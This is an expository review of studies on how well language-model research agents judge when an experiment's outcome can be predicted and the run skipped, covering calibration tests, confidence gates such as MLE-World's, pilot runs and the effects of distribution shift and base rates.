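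Fifteen models took the test, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With each answer, the model rated from 1 to 5 its confidence, the difficulty of the question, and the feasibility of predicting the outcome without running the experiment. The feasibility rating is very close to the judgement a research agent makes when deciding whether to skip an experiment. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own fields and used the same three rating scales.

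The models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right, and the experts got about 20%. These are poor scores. Guessing on a multiple-choice question with three or four options and one right answer succeeds 25–33% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, got 36% of those questions right, and the experts got 27%. On numerical questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 13% right and the experts got 9%.

The experts could tell which outcomes were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the confidence they reported, and it was no better on questions they rated 5 for feasibility than on those they rated 1.

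Even the experts' best predictions would not justify skipping many tests. At 80% accuracy, relying on a prediction without testing it makes sense only if an error costs less than five times as much as the test. With *L* at 20 and *c* at 1, the experts should test even these predictions. The most predictable group was also small, at most about a fifth of the tasks, given the experts' overall accuracy of 20%. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is not worth confirming, though the experiment may well be worth running to find out what happens.

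The models, too, were more accurate on questions that experts had rated more feasible or less difficult, but the models' own ratings did not identify those questions. A research group could therefore have an expert rate whether an outcome is predictable before the agent decides whether to test it. A rating takes much less expert time than most laboratory experiments.

### How far the result reaches

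Sehwag and colleagues describe their result as a failure of calibration. Strictly, ratings from 1 to 5 test discrimination, which is whether a model gives higher ratings to the predictions it gets right, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Such a coarse scale can also hide differences in confidence, especially when a model gives only high ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 4.66, and it was right 17% of the time.

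The claim that confidence was unrelated to accuracy is also slightly too strong for some models. The following figures are for questions asked without extra background information.

| | Multiple-choice: accuracy, mean confidence | In words: accuracy, mean confidence | Numerical: accuracy, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34%, 3.8 | 18%, 3.7 | 14%, 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29%, 4.0 | 17%, 3.8 | 13%, 2.8 |
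| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21%, 4.8 | 14%, 4.7 | 14%, 4.4 |
| Experts | 27%, 3.3 | 22%, 3.1 | 9%, 2.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were much less confident about numerical questions, where they did worst. This shows some ability to tell which predictions are likely to be wrong, but a limited one, because recognizing that a question asks for a number requires no knowledge of the experiment. The models were almost as confident when answering in words as on multiple-choice questions, where they were right far more often.

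A confidence score can come from sources other than the model's own statements. Sehwag and colleagues used stated confidence partly because commercial models often don't expose their internal probabilities, and partly because those probabilities apply to single words or parts of words, not to whole claims. The classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained on internal activations suggest that a model's activations contain more information about its errors than its statements do. Weak self-assessment is an old problem in research agents. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when evaluating its own work.

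Sehwag and colleagues also had to turn off the models' web search, because a model could otherwise have looked up the published result. A working research agent can read earlier studies of similar systems, and this may be much of what makes an outcome predictable. One expert, asked for a value measured in collisions of gold nuclei, rated the question very feasible and answered 0.4, which was within the accepted range. The expert cited an earlier run of the same experiment that had found about 0.4, and named the figure in the paper. At least some experts may therefore have consulted the literature while the models worked from memory, which may explain part of the gap in self-knowledge.

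However, background information did not make the models better at judging which of their predictions were right. When Sehwag and colleagues supplied relevant facts chosen by specialists, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average and confidence hardly changed. When a model wrote its own background notes before answering, its accuracy usually fell. For OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy dropped from 19.8% to 15.0% while mean confidence rose from 4.38 to 4.46. This is worrying because research agents routinely work from their own notes.

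### Taking the score from a separate model

Another option is to compute confidence outside the model that makes the prediction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against written evidence. A language model first breaks a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second, much smaller model then estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. Fixed rules turn these estimates into a verdict. For each essential condition, the system calculates the gap between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, and it uses the largest gap as the confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system abstains.

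They tried six language models in the first role, on two sets of questions. SciFact contains scientific claims with evidence sentences that people selected, and PubMedQA contains medical questions to answer from a paper's abstract. When the system had to answer every question, it was right about 40% of the time on SciFact and 35% to 56% of the time on PubMedQA, depending on the language model.

On SciFact, withholding the least confident fifth of answers reduced the error rate from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, doing the same increased the error rate for all six models, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, because the withheld answers were right more often than the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues report much larger reductions in error on both datasets when the system answers far fewer questions, and they conclude that knowing when to abstain matters more than the choice of model. The experiment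 can't really support that comparison, because the six language models only wrote the conditions, while the same small model and rules produced every verdict and confidence score.

Abdaljalil and colleagues also tested a variant on SciFact without the evidence check, so the system always answered that there was not enough information. It scored 100%, which is possible only if that was the correct label for every claim in the test. When they instead forced the system to support or refute each claim, it scored 0%, as expected if no claim had either of those labels. A score that works on these claims may not work on a mixture of true, false and undecided ones.

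The PubMedQA result is more useful as a warning. Applying a mild threshold to the confidence score made the answers worse, even though the score looked sensible and came from an independent check of the evidence. This may be because the score depends on a single condition, so a question with one clear part and several unclear ones can receive high confidence. Nobody could have found the problem without plotting the score against known outcomes.

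### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. The hypotheses came from three kinds of biological data: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the effects of disabling genes in those cells, and associations between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one cell line. For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, but never the result of the experiment that tested it directly, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

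This set-up avoids some of the weaknesses of the 1–5 ratings. Models have evidence to work from, and they state probabilities, which one can compare with outcomes. The set-up also includes 2,000 test cases for each kind of data. Half of them are true, and always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25.

Igoe and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1 means perfect ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74, so both could rank hypotheses moderately well, unlike the models that Sehwag and colleagues had tested. The two studies used different questions, evidence and answer formats, so the difference can't be attributed simply to newer models.

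The agents' probabilities were much worse than their rankings. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both significantly worse than always saying 50%. Claude Opus 5 did worse because calibration error added 0.079 to its score, while resolution subtracted only 0.050. Agent D in the first table had the same problem, since its ranking was useful but its probabilities were too inaccurate to benefit from it.

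Results for Claude Opus 5 differed greatly between the three kinds of data. The calibration gap in the next table is the average difference between a stated probability and the share of hypotheses given that probability that were true.

| Data | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on gene activity | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.338 |
| Effects of disabling genes | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.292 |
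| Genetic associations | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.202 |

The model ranked hypotheses best in the experiments on disabled genes, but its probabilities there scored worse than assigning 50% to every hypothesis. It beat that baseline only on genetic associations. An agent's calibration in one area of biology can therefore be a poor guide to its calibration in a related one.

Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning the models gave hypotheses too low a probability. Under the decision rule, this error leads an agent to drop good ideas. If a hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true but the agent estimates 10%, the agent drops it at an average loss of 2, compared with a loss of 1 for testing it.

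Some of this may be a reasonable response to an artificial test. Most drugs leave most genes unaffected, so a model with no other information should assign a low probability to a given drug affecting a given gene. But Igoe and colleagues chose the cases so that half the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made ranking worse, so the unusual mix doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Rescaling the models' probabilities to match known outcomes worked better. It brought calibration close to that of models trained specifically for the task and left the ranking unchanged, but it requires cases whose answers are already known.

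### Reacting to new results

An agent that tests in stages also has to revise its confidence by the right amount after each result. Igoe and colleagues examined this by revealing the related experiments one at a time. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones, but by more than the outcomes justified. When the open model Qwen3 answered without a reasoning step, its average changes were about eight times too large, measured in log odds. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, though less. Part of the measured overreaction is probably noise, because a model can give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice.

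An agent that overreacts to new results can stop testing too soon. Suppose an agent is 90% confident, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a new result justifies doubling the odds. Its confidence should rise to about 94.7%, just short of the 95% cut-off, so it should consider another test. If it instead changes its log odds by twice as much as it should, it will quadruple the odds, reach 97.3% and stop.

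Models also weighed different kinds of evidence in questionable ways. On the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries of a drug's effects than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the biologists' ranking of the evidence may be wrong, rather than the model's.

### Choosing which experiment to run

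Igoe and colleagues examined whether better probabilities lead to better choices of experiment. They offered each model 16 experiments with hidden results and asked which would be most informative about the hypothesis. They measured the information gained in bits, where one bit settles a question that starts at 50:50. A random choice gained 0.023 bits. Models that simply named their choice, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained at most 0.062 bits.

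They then used Ibis0, a version of Qwen3 they had trained to give accurate probabilities, to choose experiments. For each candidate experiment, a program considered a result in favour and a result against, asked Ibis0 how each would change its probability, and calculated the expected gain in information. The experiment with the highest expected gain yielded up to 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

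The comparison somewhat favours this method, because Ibis0 both guided the choice and measured the information gained. On the drug data, the method was no better than asking the leading models. Another result from the same experiment is harder to dismiss. When Igoe and colleagues asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run, it chose no better than the untrained models. Its probabilities improved the choice only when a program used them in an explicit calculation.

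## Research agents that predict a result instead of running the experiment

Some agents in machine-learning research already predict the results of some experiments instead of running them, and their developers have measured the effects. An experiment in this field is a program that an agent can write in minutes, but running it usually means training a model, which can take hours.

Most of the evidence comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants predicted the answers for a set of test examples, and only the organisers had the correct answers. An agent can enter the same competition and be ranked on the human leaderboard.

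Many of these agents build on AIDE, which drafts a few programs, then repeatedly repairs one that crashed or makes one change to the best one that works. It runs every new program and scores it on a part of the training data set aside for validation. It finally submits the program with the best validation score. Some systems use predictions to choose which program to run. Others sometimes don't run even the program they have chosen.

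### Choosing one program out of ten

FOREAGENT, the agent that Zheng and colleagues built on AIDE, writes ten candidate programs at each improvement step instead of one. A language model compares them in pairs without running them and outputs a confidence level for each choice. FOREAGENT applies a confidence threshold of 0.7 so that doubtful comparisons don't decide which candidate is selected, then runs the selected one. This gate is weaker than the one defined earlier, because FOREAGENT still runs the selected candidate however high the confidence is.

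Zheng and colleagues tested how well models predict which of two programs is better, using 18,438 pairs of programs from 26 tasks. The more accurate of their two main models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

The model also received a written report on each dataset, which made its predictions more accurate. Zheng and colleagues measured 56.7% accuracy with the code alone, 61.3% with the report, and 56.8% with a report on the wrong dataset. In one case, the report showed that the dataset had only about 5,500 training examples. The model predicted that a complex neural network would fit so small a dataset too closely, and chose a set of decision-tree models instead. The decision-tree models did perform better, while people who judged the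 same pair chose the neural network.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks, from 76% for programs that matched phrases from patents to 39% for one task with tabular data, which is worse than guessing. It also fell as the number of candidates grew. The model identified the best of five programs only 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. FOREAGENT still benefits if its choice is usually better than a random one, even when it isn't the best.

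Zheng and colleagues compared FOREAGENT with AIDE on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs of each agent per task. FOREAGENT reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time. On average, it beat 73.9% of human contestants, compared with 69.5% for AIDE.

| Task | Contestants beaten by AIDE | Contestants beaten by FOREAGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of mRNA vaccines | 100% | 100% |
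| Icebergs in radar images | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| Pressure in a ventilator | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8% | 87.7% |
| Cancer in tissue images | 99.2% | 99.2% |

About four-fifths of the average gain comes from the cactus task, and that gain may reflect only a tiny difference in accuracy. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLE-World* that 150 of the 1,221 teams in that competition scored a perfect 1, and that a score of 0.99996 beats 87.7% of entries. FOREAGENT's programs were therefore perfect or almost perfect, and AIDE's may have been only slightly worse. The evidence that FOREAGENT is faster is stronger than the evidence that it finds better programs.

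### A real run can also pick the wrong program

Zheng and colleagues also checked how often the validation score, which requires a real run, identified the program that did better on the hidden test data. It did so only 72.2% of the time, so a real run can also pick the wrong program. The real run was 22.2 percentage points more accurate than guessing. The language model's prediction was 11.5 points more accurate than guessing, about half the improvement, but it took seconds instead of hours.

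Validation scores can mislead because the validation data may differ from the test data. An agent that tries many programs and keeps the one with the best validation score will also tend to favor programs that were lucky on that data.

With the costs used earlier, a test that is wrong this often is worth running only when the agent's confidence is between about 0.72 and 0.85, compared with 0.20 to 0.95 for a perfect test.

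More runs don't necessarily help an agent that relies on validation scores. When FOREAGENT ran two candidates at each step instead of one, it beat only 64.2% of contestants, fewer than AIDE. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the validation scores, since each extra run is another chance for a poor program to score well by luck. Their explanation is plausible, but results varied so much between tasks and runs that the drop could be due to chance.

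Only 30% of the changes that AIDE made to improve a program raised its hidden test score, compared with 53% for FOREAGENT. Most changes probably don't help, and FOREAGENT's predictions probably removed many of the bad ones before they ran. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that validation scores misled AIDE, but AIDE's validation and test scores agreed on the direction of change in 79% of steps, so validation must have correctly flagged most of the failed changes.

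### Small pilots before expensive runs

An agent can also run a small version of an experiment before it decides whether to run the full one. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested how much this adds to prediction alone. They had found that language models were unreliable at forecasting a program's score, so their system only ranks programs. At each step, an agent writes 15 candidate programs. A language model is given these candidates, along with programs the agent has already run and their scores. It compares the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs the winner.

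A second version runs pilot experiments for up to five minutes before most of these choices. It might train a candidate on part of the data or for fewer passes. The language model then takes the results into account.

Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task. On their scale, 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
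|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Prediction only | 0.711 |
| Prediction after pilots | 0.729 |
| Real validation scores of all 15 | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper limit rather than a practical method, because Foster and colleagues ran all 15 candidates but counted only the time of the one selected. Prediction alone achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and prediction after pilots about 70%. With either version, the agent needed only about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 hours when it chose at random. A single run with either version beat a run with random choice on the same task only about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

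In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs, most of the gain from running pilots came in the first five minutes. Language models that only read the programs chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes for pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours.

A pilot can mislead if it leaves out what makes a program good. Accuracy fell when pilots omitted data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) or the schedule that adjusts how fast the model learns.

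*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns each completed experiment into a short lesson recording what happened, under which conditions, and what that implies for later choices. The agent runs a pilot only when its past experiments don't settle the question, whereas Foster and colleagues' system runs pilots whether or not the choice is difficult.

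When the agent considers a new direction, a language model retrieves the relevant lessons and judges whether they are sufficient to decide. If they are, the agent pursues, revises or drops the direction without a pilot. If not, the model identifies what is missing and designs a pilot of at most 120 seconds to test it. For example, the lessons might show that a training penalty helped small networks when the agent is considering it for a large one. A two-minute pilot could show whether the penalty makes the large network's training unstable, which the earlier experiments could not.

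Wei and colleagues tested the method on 25 machine-learning research topics. A language model graded the code, its execution and the conclusions. The agent scored 0.674, and the best of three other systems scored 0.596. It used 11.4% fewer tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. Its largest advantage was in drawing conclusions that its results supported.

Without pilots, the score fell to 0.565, below the best rival's. Past experience alone was therefore a poor substitute for a test when the agent had judged that experience insufficient. It is less clear how good those judgements were, because Wei and colleagues did not compare them with what a full experiment would have shown. They also measured savings in tokens, not in hours spent running experiments.

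### Predicting the output of a run

An agent can use a ranking to choose which program to run, but if it doesn't run one, it has no output to work from. A world model predicts what a program would output, so the agent can repair a predicted error or try to improve a predicted score.

*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that runs quick steps, such as inspecting a table, and uses a language model as a world model to predict the results of slow ones, such as training a model. A small classifier estimates how slow each step will be from records of earlier running times. The choice between running a step and predicting its result does not depend on confidence in the prediction.

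In tests with three search agents on 21 MLE-bench tasks, DSWorld made the search about three to six times faster with broadly similar results. The paper also reports that DSWorld made training new agents about 14 times faster. However, its table of training times lists 335 minutes for real execution, 277 for DSWorld, and a much longer time for a different simulator, so two of the rows may be swapped.

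Skipping the resource-intensive steps regardless of confidence sounds risky, because those steps determine how good the final program is. DSWorld's accuracy also varied widely. Its predictions about whether code would run were right 95% of the time, but its predictions about which program was better in pairs from Zheng and colleagues' collection were right only 51.8% of the time, which is close to guessing.

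The search may have worked anyway because agents waste many runs on programs that crash. In one set of tests by Ko and colleagues, 84% of AIDE's runs ended in a crash. They also gave an agent four candidates at a time and had it choose at random among those that their own world model predicted would work. This raised the share of choices that produced a valid entry from 26% to 42%, and the average share of leaderboard entries beaten by 5.5 percentage points. Choosing the candidate with the best predicted score added only another 0.7 points.

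The world model MLE-World is a small language model trained on records of 497,056 programs that agents wrote and ran for 17 MLE-bench tasks. More than half of these programs crashed, and 7% ran out of time. MLE-World receives a program, a list of the installed software, a description of the data and the time limit. It predicts the program's error type (if any), printed output and validation score, and whether the program would produce a file to submit.

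On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the trained model's predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model without this training. Two outputs match if they would lead an agent to the same repair or, for successful runs, if their main scores are within 15%. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human labels in 96.7% of a sample.

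Part of this advantage comes from what MLE-World has learned about the tasks, and it is less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Its predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one for 78% of programs, compared with 19% for the general-purpose model. Predicting the typical score for each task was that accurate for 55% of programs. MLE-World did worst on timeouts, with a match rate of 46%, because it has to estimate how long a program will run from the size of the model and the data.

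### How the MLE-World gate decides

The gate takes its confidence score from the probabilities MLE-World assigns to its first token, not from a confidence level written in the output. That token stands for one of 82 outcomes, either a run without errors or one of 81 types of error, and the score is the highest probability among them.

This is the probability of whether and how the program will crash. It doesn't directly measure whether the predicted validation score is right, but Ko and colleagues found that predicted scores were also more accurate when confidence was higher. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the laboratory predictions in the previous section, where models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

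At each step, the agent writes four candidates, and a search method selects one. The gate then applies these rules:

- if MLE-World predicts a better validation score than any the agent has achieved so far, run the program;
- if it predicts any other success, run the program only if confidence is below 0.50;
- if it predicts a crash, run the program only if confidence is below 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method;
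- if it predicts a timeout, don't run the program.

Predicted successes and predicted crashes have separate thresholds partly because their run times differ so much. The median run took 115 seconds for a predicted success and 3 seconds for a predicted failure. Checking a predicted crash takes little time, and it gives the agent the exact error message to work from.

In this invented example, an agent is classifying photographs of diseased leaves, and its best measured validation score so far is 0.950. It writes four new candidates.

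| Candidate | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works and scores 0.941 | 0.93 |
| B | Works and scores 0.946 | 0.72 |
| C | Crashes because a column is missing | 0.64 |
| D | Runs out of time | 0.58 |

The simplest search method picks the candidate with the best predicted score, which is B. The predicted 0.946 wouldn't be a new best, and 0.72 is above the threshold of 0.50, so the agent doesn't run B. It uses B's predicted output to plan its next change and saves perhaps two minutes.

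If the predicted score had been 0.953, the agent would have run B however high the confidence was. A real score of 0.944 would have exposed the mistake, and the agent would have kept its old best program. If the search had selected C and the threshold had been 0.56, the agent would have repaired the predicted error without confirming it. With a threshold of 0.83, it would have run C for a few seconds to get the real error message.

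The gate doesn't help if B would really have scored 0.955, because the agent doesn't run B and so can't discover that it has passed over its best program. Running every predicted new best catches overly optimistic predictions but not overly pessimistic ones. One of the five search methods that Ko and colleagues tested partly compensates by adding a bonus to the predicted scores of uncertain candidates. The bonus makes the method more likely to select a candidate that MLE-World has underrated, but the gate may still prevent the run.

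The decision rule justifies skipping a run at a confidence of 0.50 only if a wrong prediction is at most about twice as bad as having to do the run. Ko and colleagues instead chose their thresholds by experiment. On the 1,700 test programs, a threshold of 0.50 would have saved 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes, but 17.8% of the predictions used in place of runs would have been wrong. A threshold of 0.90 would have saved only 67.7% of that time, and the error rate would still have been 15.5%.

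The confidence score does little to separate good predictions of success from bad ones. At a threshold of 0.50, the gate accepts nearly all of these predictions, and which programs run depends on the rule about new bests.

### What the gate saves

Ko and colleagues ran each of the five search methods with and without the gate on all 17 tasks, with three 12-hour trials per task. The table shows the average hours each trial spent running programs and the average share of leaderboard entries its final program beat. The last column includes the standard error of the change.

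| How the search uses the four candidates | Hours without gate | Hours with gate | Entries beaten without gate | Entries beaten with gate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises one program repeatedly | 8.3 | 5.7 | 51.3% | 55.4% | +4.1 ± 6.4 |
| Compares them in pairs | 7.8 | 5.1 | 47.1% | 48.3% | +1.2 ± 4.1 |
| Merges them into a new program | 7.9 | 4.8 | 47.5% | 52.1% | +4.7 ± 1.3 |
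| Picks the best predicted score | 8.9 | 6.0 | 50.2% | 52.9% | +2.7 ± 2.1 |
| Adds a bonus for uncertainty | 8.9 | 6.2 | 52.1% | 51.1% | −0.9 ± 2.4 |

AIDE without a world model spent 9.9 hours running programs and beat 45.4% of entries. The gate reduced running time by 30% to 40% for every method. Most changes in quality were small compared with their standard errors, except for the method that merges candidates, which improved. Skipping runs could improve results because the agent can use the saved time to try more programs.

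Ko and colleagues tested whether the confidence score was responsible for the savings by comparing the gate with one that made each optional run with a 50% chance. Both gates ran every program predicted to be a new best and skipped those predicted to time out. In eight-hour trials of the method that picks the best predicted score, the confidence gate used 4.5 hours of running time and the random gate used 5.5. The final programs were about equally good.

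Ko and colleagues conclude that the savings depend on which runs the gate skips, not only on how many. That is probably right, but confidence may have little to do with it. The confidence gate skips almost all predicted successes, which are the long runs, while the random gate lets half of them go ahead. A gate that ignored confidence and skipped every predicted success except a new best might save just as much. The experiment also gives no evidence that confidence protects quality, since skipping runs at random did no measurable harm.

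These savings leave out the resources needed to build MLE-World. Training it took about 43 hours on eight graphics processors, or roughly 340 processor-hours. The gated searches spent about four hours less per trial running programs than AIDE did. If each trial uses one processor, it would take roughly 80 trials to save as much processor time as the training used, without counting the half a million runs that supplied the data. A group that already has such records would therefore benefit much more than one that would have to create them.

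### Real runs settle the final result

All of these systems use predictions to guide the search but get their final result from a real run. FOREAGENT and the system from Foster and colleagues run every program they select. The agent from Wei and colleagues runs a full experiment on the directions it decides to pursue, and MLE-World's agent submits only programs that it has run. DSWorld replaces more of the real work, but its agent must still run its final program to produce the file of answers that MLE-bench grades.

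A wrong prediction in these systems therefore wastes time or loses a good program, but it doesn't put a false score into the final result, so *L* in the decision rule is small. That is why predictions that are right 61.5% of the time can be useful here, although they would be far too unreliable to support a claim that an agent published without testing.

The same arrangement would work less well for a research paper. A competition entry needs only one good program, while a paper also has to explain why the program is good. Researchers usually do this by removing one part at a time and measuring how much worse the program gets. An agent expects these weakened versions to score below its best program, so MLE-World's gate would skip running almost all of them. The headline score would come from a real run, but the evidence for the explanation would be predictions. MLE-World's predictions also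 look like ordinary program output, with training logs and scores, so an agent that used them in a paper would have to label them clearly as predicted.

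## Why a good record may not cover the next case

An agent's confidence scores, and the thresholds for acting on them, come from past cases in which someone compared predictions with results. The scores can be accurate for those cases and still mislead on the next one if that case is of a different kind, if the agent acts only on its most promising predictions, if a conclusion depends on many uncertain steps, or if the agent never tests the predictions it is most confident about.

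### Tasks outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers trained or checked a predictor on and the cases an agent now uses it for. MLE-World matched the real output of 77.9% of new programs, but those programs were all for the 17 competitions in its training data. Ko and colleagues also tested it on 300 programs for three competitions they had left out of training: grading eye disease in retinal photographs, detecting objects in 3D, and classifying catheters in chest X-rays.

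| What MLE-World predicted | Familiar competitions | New competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Program's output | 77.9% | 53.3% |
| Type of error, if any | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Validation score, within 5% | 78.1% | 44.7% |

The new competitions don't seem to have been harder in general, because two general-purpose models without MLE-World's training each did about as well on them as on the familiar ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 41.1% of outputs on the familiar competitions and 42.1% on the new ones, and Qwen3-Coder-Next matched 17.8% and 21.1%. MLE-World probably lost the benefit of knowing details of particular competitions, such as the score a typical program gets. It still predicted outputs on the new competitions better than either general-purpose model, matching 44.7%, though that figure is uncertain by about seven points because most of the new programs crashed and produced no score.

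Replacing a run with a prediction that is right 77.9% of the time makes sense as long as an error wastes less than about 4.5 times the resources the run would use. At 53.3% accuracy, the limit falls to about 2.1 times. An agent that still assumed 77.9% in a new competition where its accuracy was 53.3% would therefore skip runs it should have done. A confidence score can prevent this only if it falls along with accuracy, and someone has to check that on cases of the new kind.

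### Six laboratory campaigns replayed

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) replays six campaigns from published laboratory studies to test how well agents choose experiments. An agent starts with some measured designs, such as variants of an enzyme, and orders more measurements in three or four batches. It can measure only 2% to 11% of the available designs. At the end, it delivers a small program that predicts how good any other design would be. In five campaigns, the agent receives values that the original researchers recorded. In the sixth, on catalysts for making propylene, the values come from a model that the researchers had fitted to their data.

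To pass, an agent must score well enough on both discovery and learning. The discovery score depends on how many good designs the agent measured. In the biosensor campaign, for example, the agent looks for variants of a protein that respond to lead but not to zinc, and at least 21 of the 30 it orders must qualify.

The learning score measures how well the delivered program ranks designs that the agent could not order. Each design's true value, measured above a baseline, is multiplied by 1/log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its rank, so the top design counts in full, the second 63%, and the third 50%. The total is divided by that of a perfect ranking to give a score between 0 and 1. The passing mark ranges from 0.37 to 0.70 across campaigns.

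Wen and Liu also tried simple predictors that ordered no measurements, such as a statistical model fitted to the starting data. For each campaign, the table gives the best predictor's score as a fraction of the passing mark, so 1.00 would pass. A score of 0.82 means that the predictor reached 82% of the passing mark, not that 82% of its predictions were right.

| Campaign | Goal | Best learning score without new measurements | Agent trials passed, out of 30 |
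|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | More active DNA-cutting enzymes | 0.82 | 8 |
| Propylene | Catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 0.68 | 6 |
| Coercivity | Alloys that resist demagnetisation | 0.58 | 5 |
| Suzuki | Conditions for a reaction that joins carbon compounds | 0.44 | 12 |
| Oxygen evolution | Catalysts that release oxygen from water | 0.18 | 13 |
| Biosensor | Proteins that detect lead but not zinc | 0.04 | 7 |

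The existing data were nearly good enough in the nuclease campaign (0.82) and almost worthless in the biosensor campaign (0.04) because only the nuclease data covered the components of the new designs. Those data covered 2,088 single changes to the enzyme, and the new designs combined several changes. The biosensor data covered only positions in the protein that the new designs left unchanged. Wen and Liu had restricted the biosensor data on purpose, because similar measurements across the whole protein would have reached about half the passing mark.

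Existing data can also be misleading. In the propylene campaign, the starting data include alloys of copper and one other metal in equal parts. Indium is inactive in such an alloy, yet it is the best single metal to add to copper in small amounts. Tin is active in the equal-parts alloy but is not a good addition in small amounts.

These results can't show how often researchers could skip new measurements in general. Wen and Liu designed the campaigns so that none of the predictors they tried would match their reference solution without new measurements. Those predictors were simple rules and statistical models, not language models with knowledge of the literature.

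Ten agents then attempted each campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 trials passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. Success on one campaign poorly predicted success on another. Opus 5.5 passed every trial on the nuclease and oxygen evolution campaigns but none on the biosensor campaign, although three trials per campaign are too few for a precise comparison. The agents may also have remembered some of the published results from training.

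Of the 129 failed trials, 29 fell short only on discovery, 34 only on learning, and 66 on both. In 19 of the 24 failed trials in the propylene campaign, the agent found enough good catalysts but could not rank the unmeasured ones well enough. An agent can therefore have an excellent record of finding good designs and still be unable to predict which designs it could safely leave untested.

### Rare successes and lucky winners

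Suppose a filter flags 90% of true hypotheses (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of false ones unflagged (its specificity). If 5% of 1,000 hypotheses are true, the filter flags 45 of the 50 true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged hypotheses, or 32%, are true.

If half of the hypotheses were true, 90% of the flagged ones would be true. Researchers often test predictors on equal numbers of true and false cases, as Igoe and colleagues did. Someone who applied the resulting figure where true hypotheses are rare would greatly overestimate how many of the flagged ones are true.

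The share of successes can vary widely even within one study. In the data behind the nuclease campaign, Wen and Liu found that it ranged from 0.5% to 76% between groups of variants. The same filter would give very different results across that range:

| Share of candidates that are good | Share of flagged candidates that are good |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 76% | 97% |

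Under the original costs in the decision rule, an agent should drop a hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true and test one with a 32% chance. The filter is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but it can't replace the test. For 95% of flagged hypotheses to be true at a 5% base rate, the filter would have to flag only about one in 400 false ones. Its rejections are much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 hypotheses it leaves unflagged are true. An agent can reasonably drop all 860, though it would lose a tenth of the discoveries.

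An agent that picks the program with the highest predicted score will tend to pick one the predictor has overestimated, even if the predictor is right on average. Suppose ten programs would all score exactly 80%, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten predictions will typically be about 83%, and with 100 programs it will be about 85%. When the programs really differ, the one with the highest prediction is likely to be better than average but still worse than predicted. MLE-World guards against this by running every program predicted to be a new best.

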